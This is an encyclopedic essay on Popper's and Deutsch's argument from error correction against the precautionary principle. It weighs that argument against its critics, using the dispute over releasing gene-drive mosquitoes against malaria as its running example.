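# The argument from error correction against precaution: Popper, Deutsch and their critics

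## Fallibilism, precaution and the argument between them

The argument from error correction against precaution, in the philosophy of knowledge and political philosophy, starts from human fallibility, the idea that anyone may be wrong about anything. Its defenders conclude that safety comes from finding and correcting mistakes quickly, and that a policy of avoiding whatever nobody has shown to be safe leaves people less safe. The argument draws mainly on the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the physicist David Deutsch. Critics question whether it holds when a mistake destroys the people or institutions that would have corrected it.

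### A release that nobody can fully predict

One example is the choice of whether to release mosquitoes that carry a gene drive. An organism ordinarily passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that far more than half of the offspring inherit, so a chosen trait, such as resistance to the malaria parasite, can spread through a whole wild population. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied the technology early on and reached the conclusion stated in the title of the National Academies' *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016). The committee found that the effects of gene drives are hard to anticipate because drives are designed to spread fast. It recommended testing in phases, from the laboratory to the field, with an ecological risk assessment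 before any release, but it did not ask researchers to stop.

In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of more than 1,500 states, agencies and private organisations, voted on whether to go further and adopt a moratorium. The draft motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), would have had members put off any release of modified wild organisms able to replicate in nature, including gene-drive organisms, until a later congress voted otherwise. The drafters argued that such engineering is irreversible and its effects unforeseeable, and they appealed to the precautionary principle. The assembly amended the motion and then narrowly rejected it, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* records. The margin was a single vote according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes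 on gene editing in conservation* (2025), an account by campaigners who wanted the moratorium. Each side had an open letter signed by more than 100 scientists.

In August 2026, the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu argued in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* that countries need to test gene drives themselves to find out whether they work. Malaria caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and Africa bore 95% of the burden. The tools that had held the disease back are now working less well, because some mosquitoes survive key insecticides and parasites are becoming less sensitive to frontline drugs. Funding is $3.9 billion a year, against a target of $9.3 billion.

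Neither side claims to know what a released gene drive would do. The drafters of the moratorium see this uncertainty as a reason to wait, since nobody can call back an organism that breeds and spreads by itself. Okumu argues for trials because only they can supply the missing evidence, and people go on dying in the meantime. The positions are closer than they first look, since the drafters wanted contained research to continue and Okumu asks for tests, not immediate release across a continent. They disagree about whether any of the research should take place in the open environment.

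### Fallibilism

The ignorance is unusually plain in this case, but according to fallibilism, a widely held view, some remains in every case. Fallibilists hold that any of our beliefs may be mistaken and that nobody can make any of them certain. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, the philosopher Stephen Hetherington explains the view in terms of justification, saying that a person's evidence for a belief, however good, is never conclusive and leaves room for rational doubt. This holds even for arithmetic. Although 2 + 2 = 4 could not be false, a person comes to believe it through memory, a teacher or a proof, and each of these sometimes misleads people.

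Fallibilists do not claim that all beliefs are false, or that scientific theories are "only theories" and therefore wrong. Nor do they claim that a doubt should prevail merely because someone could rationally raise it.

Fallibilism differs from scepticism, which denies that people have knowledge or justified beliefs at all. Most epistemologists are fallibilists and hope not to be sceptics, though they still debate whether a fallibilist can consistently avoid scepticism. In *Fallibilism*, Rescher (1998) states the usual position on science, which is that knowledge is available but always provisional. An entomologist can therefore know that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry malaria, and act on it, while granting that some part of the accepted account may turn out to be wrong. A thoroughgoing sceptic would have no better grounds for using a bed net against malaria than for using a charm. Fallibilism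 also applies to both sides of a dispute about risk, so a developer who forecasts that a gene drive will do no harm and a campaigner who forecasts harm may each be mistaken.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper argued that people can learn without certainty through conjecture and criticism, by guessing at answers and then trying to find what is wrong with them. In his account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, inquiry begins with a problem rather than with observations. Someone proposes a theory that goes beyond what anyone yet knows, deduces consequences from it, and checks them. Preferably these are risky consequences that would be surprising if the theory were false. A theory that fails is open to rejection. One that passes stays in use until it fails a later test or a better theory replaces it.

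A theory can never do more than stay in use, for a logical reason. Suppose a theory $T$ implies an observation $O$. If $O$ does not occur, $T$ is false. If $O$ does occur, $T$ may still be false, because other theories may also imply $O$ and $T$ has further consequences that nobody has checked. Scientific theories are universal ("all As are X"), so no finite number of favourable cases can prove one, but a single genuine counter-instance can refute it. Popper's favourite example was Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein deduced that heavy bodies bend light, which the physics of the day made highly improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 confirmed the prediction. Popper called such a result corroboration, meaning that the theory has survived a hard test, not that it has been shown to be true.

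The same reasoning applies to safety. "This organism is safe" amounts to the universal claim that no release, in any place or season, will lead to serious harm. A hundred harmless trials do not rule out harm in the next one. On Popper's account, then, trials can expose a danger, and a claim of safety can survive serious attempts to refute it, but no number of trials can establish that the claim is true.

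Refutation is not certain either, because a measurement may be wrong. Researchers have to decide which observations to accept, and Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which a later court may overturn. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when they seem firm enough for the time being, not because they have reached rock.

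Other fallibilists give evidence a larger role than Popper did. Popper rejected induction, the kind of inference in which repeated experience makes a general claim more credible. The philosopher of science John Norton accepts it, and argues in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) that experience can make it extremely unlikely, though never impossible, that a claim is false. On either view, a regulator cannot call a mosquito certainly safe. A regulator who agrees with Norton may still call it very probably safe, while one who agrees with Popper may say only which tests it has passed.

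Popper thought we should stop looking for certainty and look for truth instead, "chiefly by searching for mistakes, so that we can correct them" (reprinted in Brain Pickings' *In Search of a Better World*, 2017). Error correction in the full sense means noticing a mistake, finding its cause, devising a remedy and applying it. The remedy is itself a conjecture and may also be wrong. Nobody can know the remedy in advance. Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*).

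### Two forms of the precautionary principle

Precautionary restraint means holding back from an action because it might cause serious harm, before anyone has shown that it would. Nearly everyone practises it sometimes. The precautionary principle makes it a rule for public decisions, and the weak and strong forms of that rule require very different things.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government that wants to restrict gene drives therefore need not wait for proof that they do harm. But the principle applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage,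 recommends only cost-effective measures, and does not require the developer to prove anything.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that existing methods of risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. They agreed that when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, its proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. In their announcement, the organisers went further than the statement, writing that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness".

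The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with new technology. Under the Rio wording, a gene drive with unknown effects may go ahead unless a government finds a restriction worthwhile. Under the Wingspread wording, it stays in the laboratory until its developers have made their case.

The strong precautionary principle, in its plainest version, is the rule that an activity should not go ahead until someone has shown it to be safe. The Wingspread statement is slightly weaker. It specifies who bears the burden of proof but not how much proof is enough, and it calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, "including no action". A regulator could read it as requiring reasonable evidence or as requiring certainty, which fallibilists think nobody can have.

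### Three kinds of error

Releasing the mosquitoes might be a mistake, and so might keeping them in the laboratory. How much a mistake matters depends partly on what people can still do afterwards.

Some errors can be undone. In *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026), the writer Maya Rosen describes a modified mosquito from the British company Oxitec that carries no gene drive. Its inserted gene kills female offspring before they mature, while males survive and pass the gene on for a few generations until it dies out. Sustained releases of Oxitec's engineered males cut a wild mosquito population by 80% in the Cayman Islands and by about 95% in a trial in Juazeiro, Brazil. If something went wrong, the operators could stop the releases, and the gene would disappear by itself.

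Other errors are permanent but leave people able to learn from them. A gene drive that damaged an ecosystem might be one. The National Academies committee said in its full report, quoted by The Nature Institute, that drives could persist in the environment and cause irreversible effects. Nobody could restore a species lost in this way, but biologists could still work out what had happened, and governments could still forbid a repetition. Waiting can be an error of the same kind. If gene drives would have worked, the children who died of malaria during the delay cannot be brought back, but the survivors can still change the policy.

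A disabling error is a mistake that removes the ability to notice or correct mistakes, for example by killing those who would correct it. Deutsch comes close to this idea in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that any disease can in principle be cured, except for brain damage that has dispersed the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. Doctors might repair the tissue, but they would have no information with which to restore the person. The damage disables the patient but not the doctors, who can study the case and treat the next one better. Whether an error is disabling therefore depends on whose ability to correct mistakes is being considered. The argument against precaution is hard to defend when an error would disable a whole civilization, with nobody outside it to learn from the mistake.

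### The argument and its central question

The argument against precaution starts from the premise that all knowledge is fallible, so nobody can know that a new activity is safe or that doing without it is safe. People will make mistakes whatever they choose, and their protection is the ability to find and correct those mistakes quickly. That ability grows only when they try new things and criticise the results. A rule against everything not known to be safe, which Deutsch calls "blind pessimism", slows this growth. The conclusion is that such a rule makes people less safe, because it keeps the dangers they already live with and withholds the knowledge they would need against the next one.

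Every step of the argument from error correction assumes that someone will be left to correct errors. The argument applies well to errors that people can undo, and it has some bearing on permanent errors that they survive. Can a theory of knowledge based on conjecture and correction also justify going ahead when an error might disable the process of correction?

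## Popper's piecemeal social engineering

Popper worked out what human fallibility means for political action in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which first appeared in 1944 and became a book in 1957, and in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called the two works his "war effort". They attack historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people who know them predict its course. They also attack the plans for remaking whole societies that Popper thought historicism encouraged. He proposed piecemeal social engineering instead, which is reform through limited changes whose results people check and correct.

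### The method

Popper's piecemeal reformer tries to remove particular evils rather than achieve an ideal. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, quotes Popper's advice to fight "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" instead of pursuing its greatest good. Popper's moral reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his politics, was that suffering calls directly for help, while nobody has a similar duty to make a contented person happier. His practical reason was that people know misery from experience, so they can agree about it more easily than about forms of happiness that nobody has yet tried. His list of evils included poverty, unemployment, war and disease.

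Next, the reformer changes one institution. This needs only a modest blueprint, such as one for health insurance or an arbitration court. The reformer then compares the change's intended and actual results. Popper thought people run such experiments all the time, according to *Popper 1944*, Knowt's study notes on his text. A grocer runs one by opening a shop, and a government runs one by introducing a sales tax. Scientific reformers differ mainly in that they assume every measure has drawbacks, look for them, and adjust the measure when they find them.

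Popper wanted social science to supply hypotheses in the form of prohibitions. One of his examples is that no government can put tariffs on farm produce and reduce the cost of living at the same time. A single country that managed both at once would refute the hypothesis.

An experiment of this kind cannot settle what people ought to want. In *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Cornelissen (2014) argues that Popper separated facts from decisions so strictly that his method can judge means but not ends, and that such a narrow view of reason makes it hard to maintain the distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering. The gene-drive dispute partly supports this criticism. A field trial could measure how far malaria fell and which other species suffered, but not how much harm to those species a given reduction in malaria would justify. Popper could answer that nearly everyone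 considers malaria an evil, which is true, but that agreement doesn't help much when the remedy threatens something whose loss other people also consider an evil.

### Why large simultaneous changes teach so little

Popper called the opposite method utopian engineering, the attempt to remodel the whole of society on a single plan. He objected to it partly on moral grounds, but mainly because the planners could not learn from what they did.

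One problem with changing many institutions at once is that the government cannot trace results to causes. If it changes ten institutions, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations of changed and unchanged institutions, and it has observed only two of them, the ones before and after the reform. If unemployment then rises, the cause may be any one of the ten changes, or two that would have been harmless separately. If the government changes only one institution, only one of its own measures could be responsible, although a bad harvest or a foreign war may still make the cause hard to identify.

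Popper also thought that larger changes have more unexpected repercussions, which force planners to improvise. He called this "unplanned planning". The planners end up making piecemeal corrections after all, but hastily and without preparation.

Rebuilding a society also faces a political obstacle, because it takes generations and inconveniences many people, who will object. Planners who want to finish need enough power to override the objections, and in silencing the objectors they lose their best evidence of what has gone wrong. They may also try to mould people to fit the new institutions. After that, no result can count as a failure, because the planners can conclude that unhappy people need more moulding.

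Alexander takes his illustrations from the Soviet planned economy. If the plan for a district called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers still made the other 200. Planners measured success by the quantity of raw materials a factory used, so sofas grew larger, and chandeliers grew so heavy that they risked pulling out of the ceiling. Nikita Khrushchev complained about this in 1957. His solution was to attach prices to things, but central planners were to set them. These cases are comic, and the people on the spot could see the mistake. The collectivisation of agriculture followed the same pattern and caused some 10 million deaths, by the encyclopedia's figure.

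Popper argued that nobody *can* have the knowledge to rebuild a society, because nobody has had enough practice at it. Alexander points out that a lack of practice shows only that nobody has the knowledge yet. He still accepts Popper's conclusion, because the Soviet planners got a great deal of practice and failed anyway. That evidence strengthens the case against utopian engineering, but the case is now a generalisation from experience, which a counterexample could overturn on Popper's own principles.

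### Removing rulers without bloodshed

Correction requires somebody who can stop a failing policy, and rulers seldom like to stop their own. Popper thought political philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. His test of a democracy is whether people can remove such rulers without bloodshed. Bailly's *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3* quotes Popper's claim that only democracy offers a framework that "permits reform without violence".

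Popper defended democracy on the modest ground that voters can dismiss their government. He did not believe that the majority is usually right, or even that the people rule anywhere, since governments do the ruling. He preferred two-party systems to proportional representation because voters cannot easily tell whom to blame under a coalition, and because a party that has clearly lost has a reason to examine its mistakes. The encyclopedia objects that in the United States one party often holds the presidency while the other controls part of Congress, which blurs responsibility in much the same way.

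The test works as a rule for preserving correction. A law abolishing elections could be a single page long and have the support of most citizens, and the ruler it entrenched might govern well. On Popper's grounds people should still refuse to try it, because if it proved to be a mistake they would have lost the peaceful means of undoing it. They do not need evidence that this particular ruler would do harm. Popper's politics therefore already contains some precautionary restraint, which he supported for the same reason as experiment, to keep mistakes correctable.

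However, the rule protects less than it might seem to. Voting out a government that has released a gene drive does not remove the mosquitoes that carry it. The mosquitoes will also soon reach the next country, where people have no vote on the government that released them.

### What nobody can predict

Popper argued against historicism on the ground that nobody can predict future knowledge. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history, so nobody can predict that course either, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Someone who plans a society's institutions fifty years ahead must make assumptions about what its members will have discovered by then, and cannot check them in advance.

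Nobody can forecast the content of an idea that no one has had, but the argument still allows many other forecasts. Popper accepted long-range prediction for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. An entomologist can also predict that fertile mosquitoes will breed, and doing so doesn't require predicting any discovery.

This argument applies to both sides in a dispute about risk. A campaigner who says that biologists will never find a way to recall a gene drive claims to know what future science can achieve, and so does a developer who says they will find one in time. The developer also cannot treat the past growth of knowledge as a law, because Popper distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that support them. In the encyclopedia's example, a pandemic could break the trend towards greater knowledge.

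### Theories that die for us

Popper urged scientists to be bold and politicians to be careful. In a talk on German radio in 1972, he explained why scientists can risk being bold: "In science we get our hypotheses to die for us" (English version in Popper (1999), *All Life is Problem Solving*).

In Popper's account, all learning has the same three stages: a problem, attempted solutions, and the elimination of those that fail. Both an amoeba and a physicist go through them. But the amoeba's expectation is part of its body, so if the expectation is wrong, the amoeba may die. Einstein put his expectation into words, which made it an object outside him that other people could attack and he could give up without dying.

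Popper's favourite case was his friend John Eccles, a brain scientist who believed that signals pass between nerve cells electrically. Popper persuaded Eccles to state the theory precisely enough for an experiment to refute it, and from 1951 Eccles and his colleagues refuted it by recording from inside the cells. Eccles, who had held the theory for nearly two decades, then accepted the rival theory of chemical transmission. Some connections between nerve cells were later found to be electrical, so he had also been wrong to abandon his original theory completely, but neither mistake harmed anyone.

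Testing a hypothesis can be dangerous, however, when the test is itself a large action. Popper wanted scientists to test a theory under the conditions least favourable to it. Someone who applied that advice literally to the claim that a gene drive is harmless would have to release it wherever it could do the most damage. If the claim were false, the test would refute it but might also destroy whatever depended on its being true. The tester would then be like Popper's amoeba, which dies with its mistaken hypothesis, except that the loss may fall on somebody else.

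The case for bold conjecture therefore supports moving as much of the testing as possible to places where only the hypothesis is at risk, such as a computer model or a sealed cage, rather than taking bold action. Both sides in the gene-drive dispute agree on such contained testing. They disagree about the next step, because a cage cannot reproduce a continent's predators and seasons, and some errors will show up only in the wild.

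Popper also insisted that trial and error needs *many* trials. Some mutations kill the organism that carries them, but the species survives because its other members do not carry the same mutation. Countries that try different policies protect one another in a similar way, since the rest can learn from the one that fails. A trial that involves the whole planet leaves no other population to fall back on if it fails.

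Popper saw this in the case of nuclear weapons. He thought optimism was a moral duty, but he did not think humanity would learn from a nuclear war. In a preface from July 1994, two months before his death, he wrote that nuclear weapons had made peace a necessary goal, because "the only alternative is annihilation". He did not think inaction was safe either, and he blamed political leaders who had accepted the arms race because any interference seemed too risky.

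### What counts as small

Suppose a team releases a few hundred gene-drive mosquitoes in one village. The release is a much smaller act than introducing a sales tax, but its consequences might in time reach every member of the species on the continent, so it is unclear whether it counts as piecemeal.

Popper's texts do not answer this directly. According to the Knowt notes, he thought piecemeal reform could be as large as rewriting a constitution, and that a series of such reforms might even change a society's class structure. Caution and readiness for surprises set the piecemeal engineer apart, but these are attitudes, and the team in the village may be very cautious. Popper himself found the label hard to apply. When he wrote the two books, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though most later readers see them as the standard case of utopian engineering. The encyclopedia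 attributes this partly to his sympathy for the Russian revolution and partly to how little outsiders then knew.

Popper wanted changes to be small so that people could trace results to their causes and readjust. A gene drive does fairly well on the first count, since it is one change to one species, but very badly on the second, because nobody can withdraw it. A new constitution affects every citizen at once, in ways that are hard to disentangle, but an assembly can amend it. If the purpose of smallness is correction, then the size of the act matters little, and the reach of its consequences matters mainly because far-reaching consequences are harder to repair. The test is then whether people could still stop or repair what they had started, an idea central to the work of David Collingridge, a later writer on technology. By that standard, a release of millions of Oxitec's males is still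 piecemeal, because their inserted gene dies out within a few generations, while a gene drive that leaks from a single cage is not.

One difficulty with this reading is that "we could correct it" is also a conjecture. Biologists might hope to undo the effects of one gene drive by releasing a second, but that release would also be irrevocable, and it is untried. Legislators have the legal power to repeal a tax, but those who live off the revenue may prevent them from using it. A fallibilist cannot insist on *certain* reversibility without in effect bringing back the strong precautionary principle. It is more reasonable to demand that the means of correction should have survived a test. Oxitec's operators can stop releasing males in one town and see whether the gene disappears. Nobody can run the equivalent test of a gene drive in the open without first making the release that they may need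 to undo.

### Reforms that depend on one another

Alexander's main objection is that some problems cannot be solved one at a time. For example, a city's transport might rate 5 on some scale. Parking charges alone would lower it to 3, because drivers have no other way to travel. New buses alone would lower it to 4, because they would run half empty at public expense. Introducing both together would raise it to 8. A reformer who makes one change at a time, and keeps only improvements, would never get above 5.

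Alexander explains this with a fitness landscape, an image the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each location stands for a combination of policies, and its height shows how well the society does under them. Someone who only steps uphill will reach the nearest peak and stop there, though it may be far below the highest. Alexander therefore recommends what he calls multifaceted social engineering, in which a government tackles linked problems together and accepts that things may get worse for a time. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War.

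A follower of Popper can accept much of this. The city could introduce charges and buses together in one district and treat them as a single trial. Alexander himself says that neither Roosevelt nor Attlee tried to rebuild the whole of society, and both had to face the voters. His example refutes the rule that reformers should change only one institution at a time, but it doesn't undermine the case for checking results and correcting mistakes.

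The descent into the valley is a harder problem for Alexander. Falling results look the same whether or not a higher peak lies ahead, and planners whose scheme is failing can always say that the sacrifices come first. A joint reform can be refuted only if its designers say beforehand how bad things may get, for how long, and what result would make them stop. Even then, they are assuming that the society could recover if they stopped.

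Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that, if advanced AI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, mindful of the turmoil of the twentieth century. Popper's case against utopian engineering does not rule out every such vision, because it applies to attempts to build the whole of an imagined society. The vision itself can be as bold as any scientific theory, and people can try out proposals from it separately.

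### Mistakes that voters cannot see

The method also assumes that somebody will notice when a policy fails, but research on public opinion suggests that many voters know little about policy and hold on to their doctrines whatever happens. Experts also find it hard to judge a reform, because they must compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and they cannot observe the latter.

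Some critics conclude that the state should do less. The independent scholar Brian J. Gladish argues that Popper's account of how knowledge evolves gives strong grounds for criticising his interventionism and for supporting free markets. Popper had a fair answer to such arguments. The claim that intervention makes matters worse is itself a hypothesis about what policies do, so people can test it case by case. Someone who favours markets can propose repealing a regulation as a piecemeal reform and then look at the results.

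Popper's best reply to the complaint about ignorant voters is that they only need to be able to tell when things are going badly and dismiss whoever is in charge. They don't have to work out why a policy failed or design a better one. This works reasonably well for harms that people feel soon and can connect with a government, such as unemployment.

It works less well for the errors at issue in a dispute about precaution. If a released organism slowly damaged an ecosystem, the responsible ministers might have left office decades before anyone noticed. The harm from not releasing it could be even harder to see. Parents who lose a child to malaria cannot tell whether a mosquito that stayed in a laboratory would have prevented the death, and they are unlikely to vote against the officials who kept it there. They could find out only from a comparison between places that used the mosquito and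 places that did not, and a country that forbids every release can never make that comparison at home.

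## Deutsch's principle of optimism and his charge against precaution

Deutsch, who conceived the universal quantum computer, adopted Popper's theory of knowledge and drew a broader conclusion from it than Popper, who had asked reformers to keep their mistakes correctable. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) argued that general caution about new things is itself a grave danger, because it slows the growth of the knowledge people will need when something goes wrong. He based this argument partly on history and partly on a claim about physics.

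### From physical law to optimism

According to Deutsch, people can make any physical change that the laws of physics permit, given the right knowledge. On this view, if no law of physics forbids curing a child of malaria, people can do it once they know how.

Deutsch's reason is that a permanent failure of that sort would be a regularity in nature. If nobody could ever cure malaria, whatever they knew, that fact would need an explanation, and the explanation would be a law of physics or follow from one. A law would then forbid the cure after all. In a review with the same title as the book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping". This conclusion depends on the assumption that every regularity in nature has an explanation.

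To get from physics to evils, Deutsch explicitly assumes that the absence of something physical law forbids need not be an evil. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but people can live well without doing so. It follows that people could remove any evil if they knew how. Deutsch calls this the principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He applies it even to death from old age, which he regards as the same general type of problem as disease.

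Deutsch's principle of optimism explains failures, but it does not imply that biologists will defeat malaria, let alone soon. His formula refers to what people can achieve in a given time with given resources, so the laws of physics may forbid a rescue by next week but permit one in a century.

The principle also needs a broad definition of "knowledge". Malaria programmes receive less than half the money they aim for, although donors know that bed nets and drugs save lives. Deutsch counts morality and political institutions as forms of knowledge, so he could reply that people have not yet learned how to get such things paid for. That reply is consistent, but it treats every failure of will as a kind of ignorance. The astrophysicist Martin Rees distinguishes the two. In his debate with Deutsch, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), he was optimistic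 about technology and pessimistic about politics.

Deutsch rejects Leibniz's optimism, the doctrine that this is the best of all possible worlds, because any course of events would fit it. His own principle is open to a milder version of the same complaint, since whenever a civilization falls, he can say afterwards that it lacked some piece of knowledge. He does name conditions that would make the principle false, for example if objective progress were impossible in a field like morality. But no historian could detect that by studying how a civilization fell, so history can illustrate the principle without testing it.

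### The duty of optimism

Popper held that people have a duty to remain optimists. He meant that the future is open and everyone helps to shape it, so people should work for a better world instead of prophesying a bad one. Deutsch agrees, and illustrates this optimism with an old story in which a condemned prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Within a year the king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. If the prisoner is going to escape through a new idea, he cannot know that idea today, so he should not plan as though it will never come.

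The prisoner, however, has nothing to lose by the bargain, because he would otherwise have died the next morning. A minister who releases a gene drive risks harming things that might otherwise have been fine. Okumu could answer that many of the children concerned will die of malaria unless something changes. The story therefore supports boldness where the present situation is terrible, but much less where people have a lot to preserve.

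Deutsch also distinguishes how hard a problem is from how likely people are to solve it. When John F. Kennedy proposed sending people to the Moon, the project needed alloys that nobody had invented, and no one could have calculated its chances. People could still reasonably expect it to succeed, because they saw no barrier except not knowing how to do it. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, adds that the way people explain failure affects whether they succeed. Those who see a failure as nature's punishment for hubris have little reason to look for its cause.

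### Blind optimism and blind pessimism

In 2003 Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He feared engineered pathogens most, but also accidents, intelligent robots and physics experiments, and he compared each new advance to another round of Russian roulette. Deutsch objects that a player's thoughts can't change the odds in Russian roulette, whereas the future of civilization depends on what people think and do. That future also depends on ideas nobody has had yet, he argues, so nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities.

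Deutsch calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it is about something nobody can know yet. Prophecy tends to be pessimistic, he thinks, because people can see the next problem more easily than its solution. In the 1970s a graduate student assured him that colour television was doomed because its red phosphor needed europium, a rare element, and the known reserves would run out after a few hundred million sets. The student was right that nobody would find another such phosphor, but screens no longer need one, and miners have since found far more europium.

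Deutsch defines two mistaken attitudes towards the unforeseeable. Blind optimism means proceeding "as if one knows that the bad outcomes will not happen". His often-cited (though perhaps unfair) example is the builders of the *Titanic*, who judged the ship practically unsinkable. Blind pessimism, which he equates with the precautionary principle, means "avoiding everything not known to be safe". A blind pessimist would build ships only to existing designs.

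Deutsch then argues that blind pessimism is a blindly optimistic doctrine. Ships built to old designs sink too, and anyone who relies on those designs is assuming that existing knowledge contains no fatal gap. The old designs were also once new, and nobody could have built the first of them under such a rule. This is his strongest point against the rule because it shows that keeping to the familiar is also risky, though it doesn't show that doing so is always riskier than trying something new.

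Deutsch adds that the precautionary rule forbids its own adoption, because modern civilization has never followed it and switching to it would be a vast, untried change. He says this paradox is more than a quibble. But it counts only against someone who wants to apply the rule to everything at once, not against a government that keeps one organism in the laboratory, since that doesn't change the course of civilization.

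Deutsch concedes that no one seriously advocates either attitude as a universal policy, and says he is criticizing the assumptions behind them, which creep into people's plans. The strength of his paradoxes depends on what "known to be safe" means. They are strongest if it requires certainty, because then nothing passes, including doing nothing, and the rule gives no guidance. If ordinary fallible knowledge is enough, many things pass, and the rule excludes only those with little evidence of safety.

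### Static societies and short-lived enlightenments

Deutsch thinks that blind pessimism has been the normal policy of human societies. A society that does not expect its knowledge to grow has no reason to think that the next ruler or custom will be better than the present one. Its people expect change to do harm as often as good, so they cling to what they have. This prevents knowledge from growing, which confirms what they expected. Such a static society may last a long time, but sooner or later it meets a problem that its customs cannot solve, and it collapses because it has no habit of finding new solutions. Deutsch explains the fall of Easter Island's statue-building civilization this way. If the islanders ran out of trees, he says, their chronic inability to solve the resulting problem is what ruined them.

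Deutsch suggests that optimism appeared now and then and a society briefly flourished. In fifth-century Athens the statesman Pericles praised public discussion as a preliminary to wise action, and welcomed foreigners even though some might be spies. Athens's rival Sparta, which put nearly all its effort into staying as it was, defeated it in 404 BCE. Athens soon recovered its democracy but never again saw rapid, open-ended progress. Florence flourished under the Medici family in the fifteenth century, until the monk Girolamo Savonarola took power in 1494 and had books, mirrors and musical instruments burned in public. Deutsch writes that if any of these experiments had lasted, people would be exploring the stars by now.

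Deutsch presents much of this as a guess. He knows of no historian who has investigated the history of optimism, and his whole explanation of why Athens became unexceptional is "I guess that its optimism was gone". The guess is worth taking seriously, but there are several reasons to doubt that it counts against precaution.

One objection concerns base rates. Deutsch says that nearly all past societies were pessimistic and that the overwhelming majority of past civilizations have been destroyed. If nearly all of them were cautious, then nearly all those that fell were cautious, whatever destroyed them. To show that caution was to blame, he would have to compare how long cautious and open societies survived. The open societies he names, apart from our own, were short-lived.

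The order of events in Athens is also a problem for Deutsch's argument. Sparta, the cautious city, won the war, and Deutsch says Athenian optimism faded after the defeat, so the loss of optimism cannot have caused the defeat. The historian Thucydides, whom Deutsch lists among the glories of Athens, counted the expedition to Sicily of 415 BCE among the city's blunders. Athens approved this bold venture after open debate and lost a fleet and an army in it.

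Deutsch's account of Florence supports free criticism better than it supports early action. Savonarola suppressed dissent and new ideas, and he did not burn mirrors for lack of safety tests. A regulator who asks for trials before a release is asking for *more* criticism of a new idea. A society can argue freely about gene drives while keeping the organisms that carry them in cages.

Another review of the book, Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*, notes that Deutsch rejects the rival explanations of Marx, Engels and Jared Diamond, who traced the dominance of the West to geography and climate. Deutsch replies that what a place offers depends on what its people know. Easter Island, for instance, was isolated because the islanders did not know how to make long voyages.

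Even so, history supports the more modest claim that many people have died for lack of knowledge that was within reach. Cholera victims must often have died within sight of a hearth on which they could have boiled their water. Such cases show that knowledge protects people, without relying on any theory about why Athens declined.

### The argument in premises

Deutsch does not number his steps, but his case against the rule comes to this:

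1. Nobody can foresee all the dangers that lie ahead.
2. People's protection against them is their stock of knowledge and wealth, and the speed at which it grows.
3. People can remove any evil that physical law does not impose, if they have the right knowledge.
4. Avoiding everything not known to be safe slows the growth of knowledge and wealth.
5. The rule therefore makes people less safe.

Deutsch supports the second premise by imagining that the climate had been a little more sensitive to carbon dioxide and that serious warming had struck in 1902. There would have been no computers to model it and almost no atmospheric physicists to explain it. Most coastal nations could not have afforded a sea wall that nearly any of them could afford now. A world with more physicists would have coped better, even though no one before 1902 had trained physicists with global warming in mind.

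Deutsch defines wealth as the whole range of physical changes that people can bring about. This explains why wealth protects them, but it also means that a group becomes wealthier when it learns to make a new plague. Whether growth in general makes people safer therefore depends on what they are learning to do. Nick Bostrom later raised this question by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn.

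To support the fourth premise, Deutsch considers a society that tries to guard against a pandemic by prevention alone, dispersing its population, restricting travel and cutting the links between regions. Such a society would be too poor to do the research that leads to new antibiotics, and people who had lived in much the same way did not escape the Black Death. The example is a good argument against a whole way of life built on avoidance, but a weaker one against a rule for particular products, because researchers barred from releasing an organism can still study it.

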